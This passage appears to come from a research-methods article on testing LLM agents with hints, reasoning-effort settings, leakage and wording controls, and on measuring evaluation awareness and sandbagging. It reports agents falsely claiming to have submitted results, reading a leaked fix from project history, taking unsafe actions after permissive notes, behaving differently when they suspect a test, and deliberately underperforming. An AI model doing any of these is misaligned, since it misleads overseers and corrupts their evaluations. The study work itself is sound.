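The interval score depends on how far a range misses the true value, whereas coverage counts every miss equally. Suppose the true value is 0.70 and an agent without the strategy hint reports 0.90 to 1.00, which scores 4.4. With the hint, it reports 0.78 to 0.82, which scores 1.9. Lower is better, so the score improves by more than half, even though both ranges miss. In the actual test, Opus's and Sonnet's typical errors shrank to two-fifths of their former size with the hint, and their ranges also narrowed.

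The average also combines one flaw that the hint solved with others it did not. Each cell shows coverage without the strategy hint, then with it.

| Hidden flaw | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity changes with temperature | 73% → 98% | 81% → 98% | 63% → 74% |
| Radiation | 70% → 63% | 52% → 43% | 40% → 67% |
| Glued joint | 77% → 80% | 70% → 72% | 63% → 67% |
| Side heat loss | 35% → 32% | 28% → 22% | 34% → 24% |

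An agent can deal with changing conductivity by turning down the heater. If the plate barely warms up, its conductivity stays close to the room-temperature value, and the simulator becomes accurate. Gentle heating also reduces the error from radiation, but the agent needs to keep the experiment short too, and the models usually didn't. Opus's typical error on these tasks fell from about 11% to 4%, but its coverage dropped because its ranges had become too narrow.

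Turning down the heater doesn't help with the other two flaws. At any power, a joint resists heat and the sides lose about the same share of it. The agent has to work out where to put the thermometers or when to stop. The hint mentions both options, but the agent needs some idea of what is wrong to turn them into an experiment.

The researchers wrote the strategy hint after watching Astra succeed on the same tasks, so they repeated the experiment on new ones. Before the new tasks existed, they recorded the outcome they would measure and what would count as success, a practice called *pre-registration*. On 34 new tasks with missing physics, the hint improved scores by a factor of 2.2 for Opus and 1.7 for each of the other two models. Coverage rose by at most 4 points.

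The replication also confirms that the models followed the advice. Opus ran a weak experiment in 93% of its runs with the hint and 6% without it, so the small change in coverage can't be due to the models ignoring the hint.

### More reasoning instead of a hint

*Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before and between its actions. Unlike a hint, a higher setting gives the agent no information about the task. Weston and colleagues pre-registered a test of Opus at maximum effort and later added other settings and models. The table shows Opus's results on the same 38 tasks. Tokens are the word fragments a model writes in, and the figures are medians per run.

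| Effort | Tokens written | Named the missing physics | Based its answer on one experiment | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (medium) | 3,500 | 35% | 39% | 62% | – |
| High | 5,100 | 65% | 72% | 76% | 2.9 times better |
| Extra high | 47,200 | 92% | 95% | 97% | 28 times better |
| Maximum | 75,700 | 93% | 99% | 93% | 23 times better |

High effort used about 1.5 times as many tokens as the default and did at least as well as the strategy hint. At maximum effort, Opus's score was no longer detectably different from Astra's at default effort, though Astra could still be up to about 1.3 times better. Opus also improved on the controls, so it was not simply reporting wider ranges everywhere.

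The dip in coverage at maximum effort came mostly from a limit on how much text a run could process. Each turn resends the whole conversation, and 33 of Opus's 198 runs reached the limit and ended without an answer. In 16 of them, Opus wrote that it had submitted its results when it had not. When the researchers doubled the limit for those 33 runs, 22 submitted an answer, and overall coverage on the tasks with missing physics rose to 99%. Evaluators who raise effort also need to check that the agent can still finish within the other limits.

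Opus improved mainly by choosing which of its existing data to trust and reporting honest ranges, rather than by copying Astra's method. Even at maximum effort, it ran a weak experiment in only 18% of its runs.

At default effort, Opus named side heat loss in none of 33 runs, and with the strategy hint its coverage was 32%. At extra-high effort, Opus failed to name the cause in only 3 of 38 runs across all the flaws, so it must have named side heat loss in at least 8 of the 11 runs where it occurred. By the same reasoning, its coverage on those tasks was at least 90%. Opus had the ability to deal with this flaw but didn't use it at default effort, even with the hint. An evaluator who tested only at default effort might have concluded that Opus lacked the ability, even after trying the hint.

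Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also improved at maximum effort, by factors of 7.7 and 11. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open-weight models, Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4, did not detectably improve. For Sonnet 4.5 and Muse, this is weak evidence that longer reasoning doesn't help, because the highest setting made them write only 1.5 and 1.3 times as much. But long reasoning does not seem to be enough without the skill to use it. Gemma wrote ten times as much and still did not improve. Qwen3.8, another open-weight model, wrote about 70,000 tokens per run at its default setting, nearly as many as Opus at maximum effort, and its coverage was 38%.

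The default settings also affect the ranking of the models. Fable 5.2 writes about six times as many tokens as Astra by default. At its low setting, which uses slightly fewer tokens than Astra's default, it named the missing physics in only 45% of its runs, and its coverage fell from 99% to 80%.

### Effort changes noticing and execution together

More reasoning can improve every step after the agent encounters the evidence, so an improvement from higher effort doesn't prove that the agent had only failed to notice something, even though nobody helped it with the response. In Opus's case, most of the gain probably came from better correction. If higher effort had only made Opus name the cause more often, and its coverage had stayed at 77% with a diagnosis and 54% without one, its overall coverage would have risen from 62% to about 75%. It actually reached 97% at extra-high effort. This rough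 calculation assumes that the newly diagnosed cases were no easier or harder than the old ones.

Reasoning effort can't be used as an instrumental variable like a randomly assigned hint, because it affects success in many ways besides helping the agent notice the simulator's flaw. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort settings for eight models on four benchmarks and found that agents changed their strategies as effort changed. On SWE-Bench Pro, the project history can contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. An evaluator could have mistaken the difference for better programming. The agents measuring thermal properties had no such shortcut,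 because they could act only through the supplied tools.

Higher effort doesn't always help. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to extra high, it solved five terminal tasks that it had failed at high effort but failed eight that it had solved. They ran each task once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggest that chance could explain such reversals. On 200 physical-reasoning questions in *CaveBench* (2026), higher effort raised one model's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered another's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

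Evaluators can learn more by running the agent with and without a hint that supplies the missing fact, at both low and high effort. If the hint helps a lot at low effort but hardly at all at high effort, the agent can probably work out the fact when it reasons for longer. If the agent fails at low effort even with the hint but succeeds with it at high effort, longer reasoning also helps it respond to the fact. Weston and colleagues ran all their hints at default effort, so they cannot make this comparison.

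### How far the findings extend

The whole study comes from one laboratory group and one kind of measurement. The researchers tried hints only on the Claude 5.5 models. They didn't test people on the tasks, so we don't know how often a trained scientist would spot the missing physics. Several effort settings, including extra high for Opus, had only one run per task.

Frochte and Schmidt (2026) found a similar gap between diagnosis and correction in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*. They gave agents descriptions and measurements of devices such as motors and asked them to build working simulations, with every model at its highest reasoning setting. In 40 runs, the agent delivered a simulation whose errors were too large for the researchers to accept, even on the data used to fit it. In 23 of these runs, the agent delivered the simulation even though its own report named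 the excess error or a limitation of the design.

The agents knew how noisy the measurements were, but not how close a fit Frochte and Schmidt required. The researchers therefore repeated three combinations of model and task that had often failed, this time with the required accuracy in the instructions. The agents succeeded in 13 of 24 runs, compared with none of 9 under the original instructions. The gain may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers chose combinations that had failed, but it shows that an agent already at its highest effort can still benefit from being told how close the fit must be.

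## How hints can mislead the evaluator

Evaluators use the gap between an agent's scores with and without a hint to estimate how often it fails to notice something. But a hint can widen or narrow that gap for other reasons. This is a problem of *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence for the validity of their benchmark, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring each part of an ability that has several parts, such as noticing a situation and acting on it.

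### Memphis: a page of notes and nine lamps

A simulated project in Cairo shows that a large gain can be hard to interpret. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol managed two human workers over chat for five afternoons in October 2026. It had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to get as many USB desk lamps as possible built from parts, and it ended up with two. The researchers then used the records to simulate the first two afternoons, with another copy of the model playing the workers, the shops and the city. The simulation scores an agent by the number of acceptable lamps delivered by the deadline.

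In half the trials, the agent also got a page of notes "left by a previous project manager". The table shows the average number of lamps over five versions of the city, with 95% intervals.

| Agent | Trials per condition | Without notes | With notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 1.0 (0.0 to 2.6) | 9.2 (7.4 to 11.2) | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2.2 (1.3 to 2.9) | 4.6 (2.0 to 7.2) | 2.4 |

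Sol's gain is clearly real. It shows that Sol can direct workers, stay within a budget and deliver lamps in this simulation, so its low score without the notes doesn't reflect a general inability to do the job. But the notes help with nearly every step from evidence to result, so the gain doesn't show how much of the trouble was noticing:

- They name the district where shops sell electronics, and explain that the staff usually know an electrician who can join wires. Without the notes, the agent has to send a worker to find this out. Until then, there is nothing for it to notice.
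- They warn that earlier managers rejected stands at 150 to 220 pounds as too expensive, and advise comparing the price with the whole budget.
- They recommend leaving parts with the electrician on the first day, which is part of the response.
- They list improvised supports that failed inspection, such as bottles and folded paper, which rules out some wrong responses.

The stands are the best candidate for a failure to notice. One costs 2% to 3% of the budget, and the agent knows both the price and the budget. In one trial without the notes, Sol turned down five folding stands and five clamp arms in the first fifteen minutes. It later had the workers strap lights to water bottles, and the lights lit the desk beside the page. Over three rounds, Ahmed and Khalil found that Sol rejected stands, bought too few or improvised them in 9 of 15 trials. Even so, Sol may have known that the price was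 a small share of the budget and expected to find something cheaper.

Other trials failed for different reasons. In one, Sol found the right parts and the electrician by itself but ordered the lights too late, and two finished lamps were two minutes from the client's door at the deadline. In another, a simulated shop should have mentioned the electrician next door but didn't. The same page of notes would have helped with all these problems.

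### Hints that would separate the causes

An evaluator could split the notes into parts and test them separately:

| Version | Example | What a gain over the placebo would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Notes of the same length about matters that don't affect the lamps | – |
| Places | "Shops in Bab El Louk sell LED modules, and their staff know an electrician." | The agent lost lamps because it had to search |
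| Fact | "A stand tall enough for a lamp costs about 3% of the budget." | It had not related the price to the budget |
| Response | "Buy every tall stand you find, and leave the other parts with the electrician on Thursday." | It needed help with the plan |

Testing each part of the notes alone is not enough, because some hints help only in combination. Suppose an agent is building lamps, each of which needs a light and a stand, and without hints it gets one of each. A hint that gets it ten lights still leaves it with one lamp, as does a hint that gets it ten stands, so each hint would look useless if tested alone. With both hints, it could build ten lamps. The evaluator should therefore also test the full notes with one part removed at a time.

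The evaluator can test the question about stands more directly by saving a run when a worker reports five stands at 180 pounds each. The evaluator then continues copies of the run, giving each copy a placebo message, "180 pounds is less than 3% of your budget" or "Buy all five," and counts the stands the agent buys. If the fact increases purchases almost as much as the order does, the agent had probably not related the price to the budget. If only the order increases purchases, the agent may have understood the price and chosen not to buy. This test also avoids running a whole project each time, which takes Sol 4 to 10 hours.

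### Hints that contain part of the solution

Leakage raises the informed score, so the evaluator blames too many failures on noticing. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, show how much the result depends on what a hint gives away. They put a file called `solution.sh`, containing a complete solution, in the agent's folder for each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The model gpt-oss-120b came across the file in 81% of runs but used it in only 37%. They then gave it more help:

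| What the agent received | Used the file | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| The file, with no further help | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| A message, when it first saw the file, to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| The solution in its first reasoning step, with no file | – | 61.7% |
| The solution in the task description, with no file | – | 76.3% |
| An instruction to find the file and run it | 95.0% | 81.7% |

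An evaluator who compared only the first and last rows would see a gain of 26 percentage points and might attribute all of it to noticing. The message to reflect reveals none of the solution, and it raised success by only 4 points. But it also didn't identify the file, so noticing could account for more than 4 points. No row tests a hint that states what the file is without telling the agent to run it, such as "`solution.sh` contains a working solution to this task". To check for leakage, the evaluator needs one hint that states the fact and another that states the response, and should also give the fact to agents that have already noticed it.

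### Hints that sound like instructions or permission

An agent may treat a hint as a new task. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, placed ten models in simulated public offices, such as one that runs a city's participatory budget. Given open prompts such as "Do what you want", the agents read the office's records in 96.9% of runs but wrote something or chose a task for themselves in only 18.7%. When asked to write a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%. A vaguer prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", had little effect, with 19% of runs producing something, compared with 17% for the same models under the open prompts.

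In the calendar task, the hint "Read the dentist's email" could similarly lead an agent to summarise the email and then book the wrong slot. The informed score would be too low, and the evaluator would blame execution. Evaluators can reduce this risk by phrasing hints as statements and checking in the log that the agent still attempted the original task.

Agents may also follow a false hint over better evidence. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a program that tracked the agent's progress sometimes reported to it that a step was done or blocked when the agent still had to do it. The agent then skipped the step, although it interpreted the same request correctly from the raw transcript. Evaluators who let software or another model write their hints should therefore check that each one is true.

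An agent can also take a hint as permission that the evaluator didn't intend to give. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), GPT-5.6 had notes made from earlier sessions in which it was told "you should prioritize speed here". The notes raised its rate of unsafe actions in all four comparisons, in one case from 7% to 29%. When it had transcripts of the same sessions instead, the rate stayed near the baseline.

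The evaluator may mistake an agent's reluctance to correct an error for a failure to notice it, as when an ordering agent knowingly copies a wrong figure. To test for this, the evaluator can do a *permission-only run*, adding "You may depart from the database's figures if you have good reason" without saying that anything is wrong. If this raises success from 10% to 70%, reluctance was probably a large part of the problem. The added sentence may also make the agent look for errors, so the evaluator should use it in control runs too.

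### Hints that make the agent suspicious

A general warning may make the agent report more problems, real or not, which raises the hit rate without raising d-prime. An evaluator without control runs would conclude that the warning had helped the agent notice problems. *The Memory Trap* reports a mild version of this effect in GPT-5.6, where notes that encouraged rigor slightly raised all three measures of excessive criticism.

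Some prompts make an agent more thorough, which helps even when there is no situation to notice. Engländer and colleagues found that telling the agent to explore and to investigate every file raised its success rate from 48.5% to 55.9% when a solution was planted in the folder, and from 40.0% to 44.5% on the original benchmark, which had no planted solution. Only 2.9 of the 7.4 points gained with the planted solution are therefore specific to it, and some of those may be due to chance.

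A specific hint can also make the evaluator underestimate the agent's ability. An agent told that the stock figure is wrong may also distrust the delivery records and refuse to order anything. It may suspect that somebody planted the fault as a test. The evaluator would then wrongly conclude from the low informed score that the agent can't find the true count. Tracking how often the agent rejects sound sources helps to detect this error.

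### Hints that save time

A hint that spares an agent a search leaves more of its budget for the rest of the task, so the agent can perform better without becoming any better at noticing things. In the final round of *Memphis*, Sol wrote 109,000 to 301,000 tokens per trial with the notes and 420,000 to 623,000 without them. The simulated clock runs while the agent works, so writing fewer tokens could by itself lead to more lamps.

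To check whether a hint helps only by saving time, evaluators can shorten the informed run by the number of steps unaided agents usually take to reach the evidence. If the gain remains, saved time doesn't explain it. Giving the unaided agent a larger budget is a less clean check because it also gives the agent more chances to notice what the hint reveals. For *Memphis*, the original project offers some indirect evidence that more time alone might not have helped much. Sol had five afternoons instead of two, and a higher reasoning setting, but still built only two lamps. However, the real city differed from the simulation.

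### When a weak hint fails

An agent may fail after a hint because it ignored or misread the hint, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it can't carry out the response. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, tested this in a task where a model had six one-line notes from earlier sessions and could look up the full record behind only one. One note described a discount as a success, but its record showed that the discount had lost customers and shouldn't be used again.

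A field in the notes specified which record the model should check first. When the field contained only the label "memory_73", Claude Opus 5 chose that record in 0 of 40 runs. When the field instead described the record as one that could overturn a plan the model wasn't currently pursuing, Opus 5 chose it in 40 of 40. Adding the label after the description brought the count back to 0 of 40. The model apparently hadn't overlooked the combined instruction, because adding a line that confirmed the instruction raised the rate by 96 percentage points, and allowing two lookups raised it by 92.

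An evaluator who used only the label and saw Opus 5 rely on the misleading note might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't act on the full record. In a follow-up that continued to a decision, the description raised the share of Opus 5's choices that agreed with the record by 100 points. The same kind of edit moved Claude Fable 5.1's choices away from the record, so a hint that works on one model may not work on another. The description's average advantage over the label was 35 points across six models, but only 7 points on a separate panel of nine. The second result failed the test that Nakayashiki had registered in advance.

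The *Memphis* notes also failed at times with Opus 5.5. In one trial, the agent rejected thirteen tall stands as too low without asking their height, despite the warning in the notes against rejecting such stands. In another, it declined a worker's offer to search a district where two shops sold tall stands.

In the first of three rounds, Opus averaged 1.6 lamps both with and without the notes. With the notes, it averaged 6.0 lamps in the second round and 6.2 in the third, compared with 1.4 and 3.6 without them. Part of the difference came from small mistakes. In two versions of the city, Opus put 20 lights on tall stands in the first round, but none counted. Seven were fastened with rubber bands and slid around, and the other thirteen used a light board of unknown voltage. In the later rounds, Opus delivered 7 and 12 lamps in those two versions. An evaluator who stopped after one round would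 have badly underestimated what Opus could do with the notes.

Before concluding that an agent can't execute, the evaluator can ask a copy of the run to state the hint and what follows from it. They should also check the agent's first relevant action, try other wordings and then move up the hint ladder. Failure is strong evidence of an execution problem only if the agent has the full steps, a scripted solver can complete them and the result holds over several runs. Even then, more reasoning may help, as it did for Opus in the tests with flawed simulators.

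### How much does wording matter?

The wording of a hint can bias the result in either direction, and studies disagree about how large the effect usually is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks, with five repeats and five paraphrases per task. Most models handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but their sensitivity to paraphrased instructions varied substantially. The paper measures this sensitivity by dividing average success on the paraphrases by success on the original wording and capping the result at 1. Paraphrases that improve average performance therefore count as showing no sensitivity, even though a hint whose wording raises the score can mislead an evaluator as much as one whose wording lowers it.

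Some apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the grader. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy was 28 percentage points under a rigid scoring method, but 0.5 points when another model judged the answers. For the four models scored both ways, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 with rigid scoring to 0.92 with the model judge. If rewording a hint changes how an agent reports a correct result, a rigid grader may mark that result as a failure.

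Other results suggest that wording often matters little. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), paraphrasing the prompts changed scores by at most 8.8 points, while scores differed by more than 32 points between agent designs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that system prompts have less influence on coding agents as models become more capable. When Engländer and colleagues renamed a solution file `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md`, agents used it in 7.0% of runs, about as often as under plainer names.

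Tests that use single questions may still understate the risk for agents. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that when an agent misreads an instruction, it can carry the mistake through its later actions.

No general figure predicts how sensitive a particular agent is to a particular hint, so evaluators have to measure it. Suppose four wordings of a hint lead to 17, 16, 6 and 15 successes in 20 runs each. The average success rate is 68%, but an evaluator who had tried only the third wording would have reported 30%. Publishing all four results lets readers see the outlier, and the uncertainty interval should account for variation between wordings as well as tasks.

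### Hints and tasks chosen after seeing the results

Ahmed and Khalil revised their notes twice, using Sol as the agent and the same five versions of the city throughout development. The last revision added advice about mistakes Sol had made in an earlier simulator. They acknowledge that the notes may therefore suit Sol better than other models. Opus's smaller gain is consistent with this, though the two agents also used different harnesses.

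The simulator also has an error that favors the plan in the notes. Its electricians never missed a promised time, but real technicians or shops did in three of five cases. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that delays of 30 to 60 minutes would have meant a loss of only 0.04 lamps per hinted trial. In a more pessimistic case, the loss would be 1.2 to 2.3 lamps, which would still leave most of Sol's gain.

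Even a useless hint can seem effective if the evaluator tries enough versions and reports the best one. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time regardless of the hint, and the evaluator tests eight wordings with 20 runs each, the best one will show a success rate of about 56% on average. Evaluators can avoid this by settling on one wording and then testing it on new tasks, preferably with a model that wasn't used to develop the hint. Weston and colleagues did this with their strategy hint, and most of the improvement remained.

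Choosing tasks because a hint works on them has the same effect. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, with or without a hint. After one run in each condition, there will be about 25 tasks where it failed without the hint and succeeded with it. If the evaluator keeps only those, the hint seems to raise success from 0% to 100%. If the agent ran the same tasks again, it would succeed about 50% of the time in both conditions.

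Fresh runs remove this illusion, but they don't make the chosen tasks representative. If an evaluator keeps tasks where the hint really helps, as the filter in *HiL-Bench* tends to, the gap is still weak evidence of how often agents fail to notice things in ordinary work. Task selection is a common weakness in benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their tasks from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some. Evaluators should report how many tasks they discarded and why, and include results for the unfiltered set.

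### Why hints are still useful

Logs and probes can suggest whether an agent noticed something, but they can't show what it would have done if it had known. A hint tests this directly, and the evaluator can add runs that rule out other explanations. Suppose that the ordering agent gives these results:

| Condition | Correct orders in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Unaided | 2 |
| Placebo | 3 |
| Permission only | 3 |
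| Told that the figure is wrong, in four wordings | 16 |
| Told the same, with fewer steps allowed | 15 |

In copies of the unaided runs, the agent also says that the figure is wrong in only 2 of 20 cases, and in control runs it rarely rejects a correct figure. An extra sentence, reluctance, saved steps and general suspicion now all seem unlikely to explain the gain, though the scores of 2 and 16 alone couldn't rule them out. The agent either doesn't notice the error or can't recognise it without help, and the hint may still help somewhat with the response.

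Engländer and colleagues combined several such checks. They had a language model read the runs in which gpt-oss-120b had seen the Terminal-Bench solution but not used it. In 50.0% of these runs the agent never mentioned the file, and in 44.6% it mentioned the file and moved on. It never said that it suspected a trap. Agents can notice things without mentioning them, so these figures alone aren't conclusive. But the neutral message asking agents to reflect also increased use of the file, which makes it more plausible that they hadn't understood the file's relevance.

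Leakage also matters less when an evaluator is measuring what an agent can achieve with help. Sol's 9.2 lamps are good evidence of what it can do in this simulation with a page of notes. If the ability were dangerous and a user could easily write such a page, an evaluator would want to know that figure, whatever caused the gain.

### What to report

Bean and colleagues recommend publishing a completed checklist with each benchmark and explaining any item skipped. For a comparison based on hints, it should include:

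1. The situation, what counts as noticing it and what counts as a correct response.
2. Evidence that the agent could discover the situation and that somebody, or a script, could complete the task.
3. The exact text of every hint, its author, when the agent sees it and which steps it helps with.
4. When the evaluator wrote or changed each hint, and which results they had already seen.
5. How the evaluator chose the tasks, how many they discarded and why.
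6. Success rates in unaided, placebo, permission-only, informed and control runs, as well as the gains.
7. False alarms, and cases where a hint made the agent reject sound information.
8. Results for each wording and each type of situation, as well as the averages.
9. The model, harness, reasoning effort and budget, and the steps, tokens and time used in each condition.
10. The method for measuring noticing, and its agreement with human judgments.
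11. The numbers of tasks and runs, with intervals that account for repeated tasks and wordings.
12. Results on new tasks and, if possible, on a model that the evaluator didn't use to develop the hints.
13. Any explanations that the experiment could not rule out.

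## When the situation is the test itself

So far, the agent has had to notice something about its task, such as a faulty calendar. It may also notice that the task is a test, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Hints work badly for studying this, partly because there is no true control run. An evaluator can repair the calendar, but any run the evaluator sets up is still a test. Evaluators usually use recorded requests from real users instead, often from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Some of those users were trying to trick the chatbot, so a model may reasonably suspect a test even there.

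An agent should change its plan when it learns that its calendar is wrong, but ideally it should act no differently when it learns that it is in a test. If it scores higher after being told it is in a test, it may behave better when somebody is watching. The formula for *n* doesn't apply here because it assumes that noticing the situation helps the agent reach the correct result.

Questions and hints can also create the awareness that the evaluator wants to measure. Asking "Is this a test?" gives the agent an idea it may not have had. Asking a copy of the agent protects the original run, but the answer shows only that the model can recognise a test when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked models about testing after an interaction. Claude Opus 4.6 identified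 tests 45.5% of the time when asked, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Neither figure measures how often the models recognised a test while they were working.

Telling a model that it is being tested has effects that are hard to interpret. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different sentences added. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the added sentence said that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The first sentence implies a test and the second denies one, so both may have lowered compliance because they sounded serious rather than because of what the models believed about being tested.

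### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to measure what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. Its forerunner, *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs*, had *influence* questions about what a model can and can't affect in the world, and *stages* questions about whether a text probably came from pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. Only the most capable models did better than chance.

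Reminding the models that they were language models raised their scores on the influence questions by 9 to 21 percentage points but had mixed effects on the stages questions. Some models may have known what a language model can do but answered as a person would, since people wrote most of the text they learned from. The reminder would then have prompted them to apply that knowledge to themselves. It helps less with the stages questions because it doesn't describe what a test looks like.

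The 2024 dataset has seven kinds of task, including some where the model must act on its knowledge of itself. The reminder generally helped there too. In the Stages-Oversight part, models see 200 real user requests from WildChat and 200 questions from published tests, and answer yes-or-no questions about where each one came from. Most models scored around or below chance. A long prompt describing how tests differ from real use greatly improved the scores of a few advanced models, but it also gave them signs to look for.

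### Recognising a test and acting on it

A later revision of Stages-Oversight suggests that some of the low scores came from models misunderstanding the questions. The original sometimes asked indirectly, for example, whether the developers would be likely to learn of a mistake in the reply. GPT-4o mini reasoned about how a system might record errors and didn't connect the question with testing. "Yes" was also always the correct answer for a text from a test, so a model's preference for one answer could be mistaken for judgment.

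The revised version is a direct question about whether the text is an evaluation prompt or a deployment prompt, with the order of the two options varied. Four of the 14 models did clearly better than chance: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The threshold was a score of about 60%, given 400 questions and a strict correction for testing 14 models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not beaten chance on the original wording.

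A second version required models to act on the distinction between testing and deployment. For example, the instructions might tell the model to reply in English to a deployment prompt and in German to an evaluation prompt. In another variant, the unusual response was to write only "I HATE YOU". Some models depart from their normal behavior more readily than others, so each model's baseline came from the same instructions with a coin flip in place of that distinction.

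Only Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly beat their baselines on both variants. The three GPT models that could classify the texts did not beat their baselines on either variant. Claude 3 Sonnet acted on the distinction even though it failed to classify the texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to pass all three tests.

The results don't establish that the GPT models noticed but couldn't act, or that Claude 3 Sonnet had awareness it couldn't report. The unusual response was correct in every question, so a model could beat its baseline without recognising anything if it was more likely to follow instructions about tests than instructions about coins. The evaluation lacks a control set of questions where the model should behave normally.

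Clearer wording raised scores, but even neutral rewording can lower them. When Nayan and colleagues paraphrased Stages-Oversight, 13 of 36 models did significantly worse, and average accuracy fell by 5.1 points. Stating explicitly that the model was being tested lowered detection in 21 of 35 models and raised it in 14.

Rewording reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its answers may still have contained information about where the texts came from. If every answer was a usable yes or no, reversing them all would have given 66.2%. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations still separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But test questions and user requests differ in topic, and a classifier can use topic to separate them even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested.

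Another experiment used texts in which the format of a benchmark question no longer indicated whether the text was a test. Gemma's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, which is no better than guessing. The best of 32 models reached only 0.622. Much of the models' apparent ability to recognise tests therefore comes from recognising the format of test questions.

### Coding transcripts for awareness of a test

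Evaluators can avoid asking the agent anything by looking for signs of evaluation awareness in its written reasoning. The coder, usually another language model, has to distinguish reasoning about what the task requires from reasoning about what the task is. Here is how this might work for the calendar agent:

| What the agent writes | Awareness of a test? |
|---|---|
| "The prompt asks for half an hour on Thursday." | No, it is referring to its instructions |
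| "The task doesn't say which calendar to use." | No, it is looking for missing information |
| "These times disagree, so I should check them." | No, it doubts the data |
| "Someone put these two emails together to see if I'd compare them." | Yes, it suspects a designer |
| "Dana isn't real, so a double booking won't matter." | Yes, it discounts the consequences |

Agents constantly refer to their instructions as "the prompt", "the task" and "the requirements". If these words counted as signs of awareness, nearly every run would appear to show it, including runs in real use, and the measure could not distinguish agents that recognize a test from those that don't. Even the word "test" is weak evidence, since a coding agent runs software tests as part of its job.

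Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, used a judge model to label whether a model's output showed awareness of being tested. The judge answered yes, no or maybe, and had to quote the words that supported its answer. Statements such as "I'll help with this task" didn't count. Speculation about what the user wanted counted only if the model also suggested that it might be in a test or simulation.

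Evaluators should also record what kind of test the agent suspects. Donnelly and colleagues separated remarks that a question looks like a test item from remarks that somebody intends to test the model. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B made the first kind of remark in 34.5% of responses and the second in none. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, the rates were 0.5% and 14.0%, respectively. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates suspected tests of capability from suspected tests of safety and links both to more frequent refusals, though only as a correlation.

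Evaluation awareness can make a model look more or less safe than it is, depending on what the model thinks the scenario is for. In some safety tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted unethically almost as often when it clearly regarded the scenario as artificial as it did overall. It was more likely to act unethically when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation than when it suspected a safety test.

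### When an agent can act but does not

An agent that notices the situation but is unwilling to respond fails both the unaided and the informed runs, just like one that lacks the skill. If it recognises that it is being tested, it may deliberately underperform, which is known as *sandbagging*, to avoid the consequences it expects from a high score.

If an agent fails to exploit a server flaw even after the evaluator has fully described it, three further experiments could help explain why.

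**Changed incentives.** The evaluator repeats the task, telling the agent in one version that a high score will lead to its wider use and in another that a high score will lead the developer to train the skill away. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time in the first version and 10% in the second, it can do better than 10%. But the stated consequences could also change how hard the agent tries without any intention to deceive, or make it suspect a test. If the scores are equal, the agent may lack the skill, disbelieve both statements or hold back regardless.

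The evaluator can give the agent a matched harmless task that takes the same steps, such as triggering the same kind of error in a practice program. If the agent succeeds at the harmless task but fails on the server, that suggests it is unwilling to do the harmful one, unless the practice program is easier. An agent that guesses why it was given the harmless task may hold back on both.

Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 150 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether they named a real institution, such as a request for a fake transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". The model QwQ-32B carried out 36.2% of the requests with real names and 69.7% of those with invented names. Forging either transcript takes the same skill, so the gap is good evidence of unwillingness rather than inability. It doesn't show whether QwQ complied more often with invented names because they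 lowered the risk of harm or because they suggested a test.

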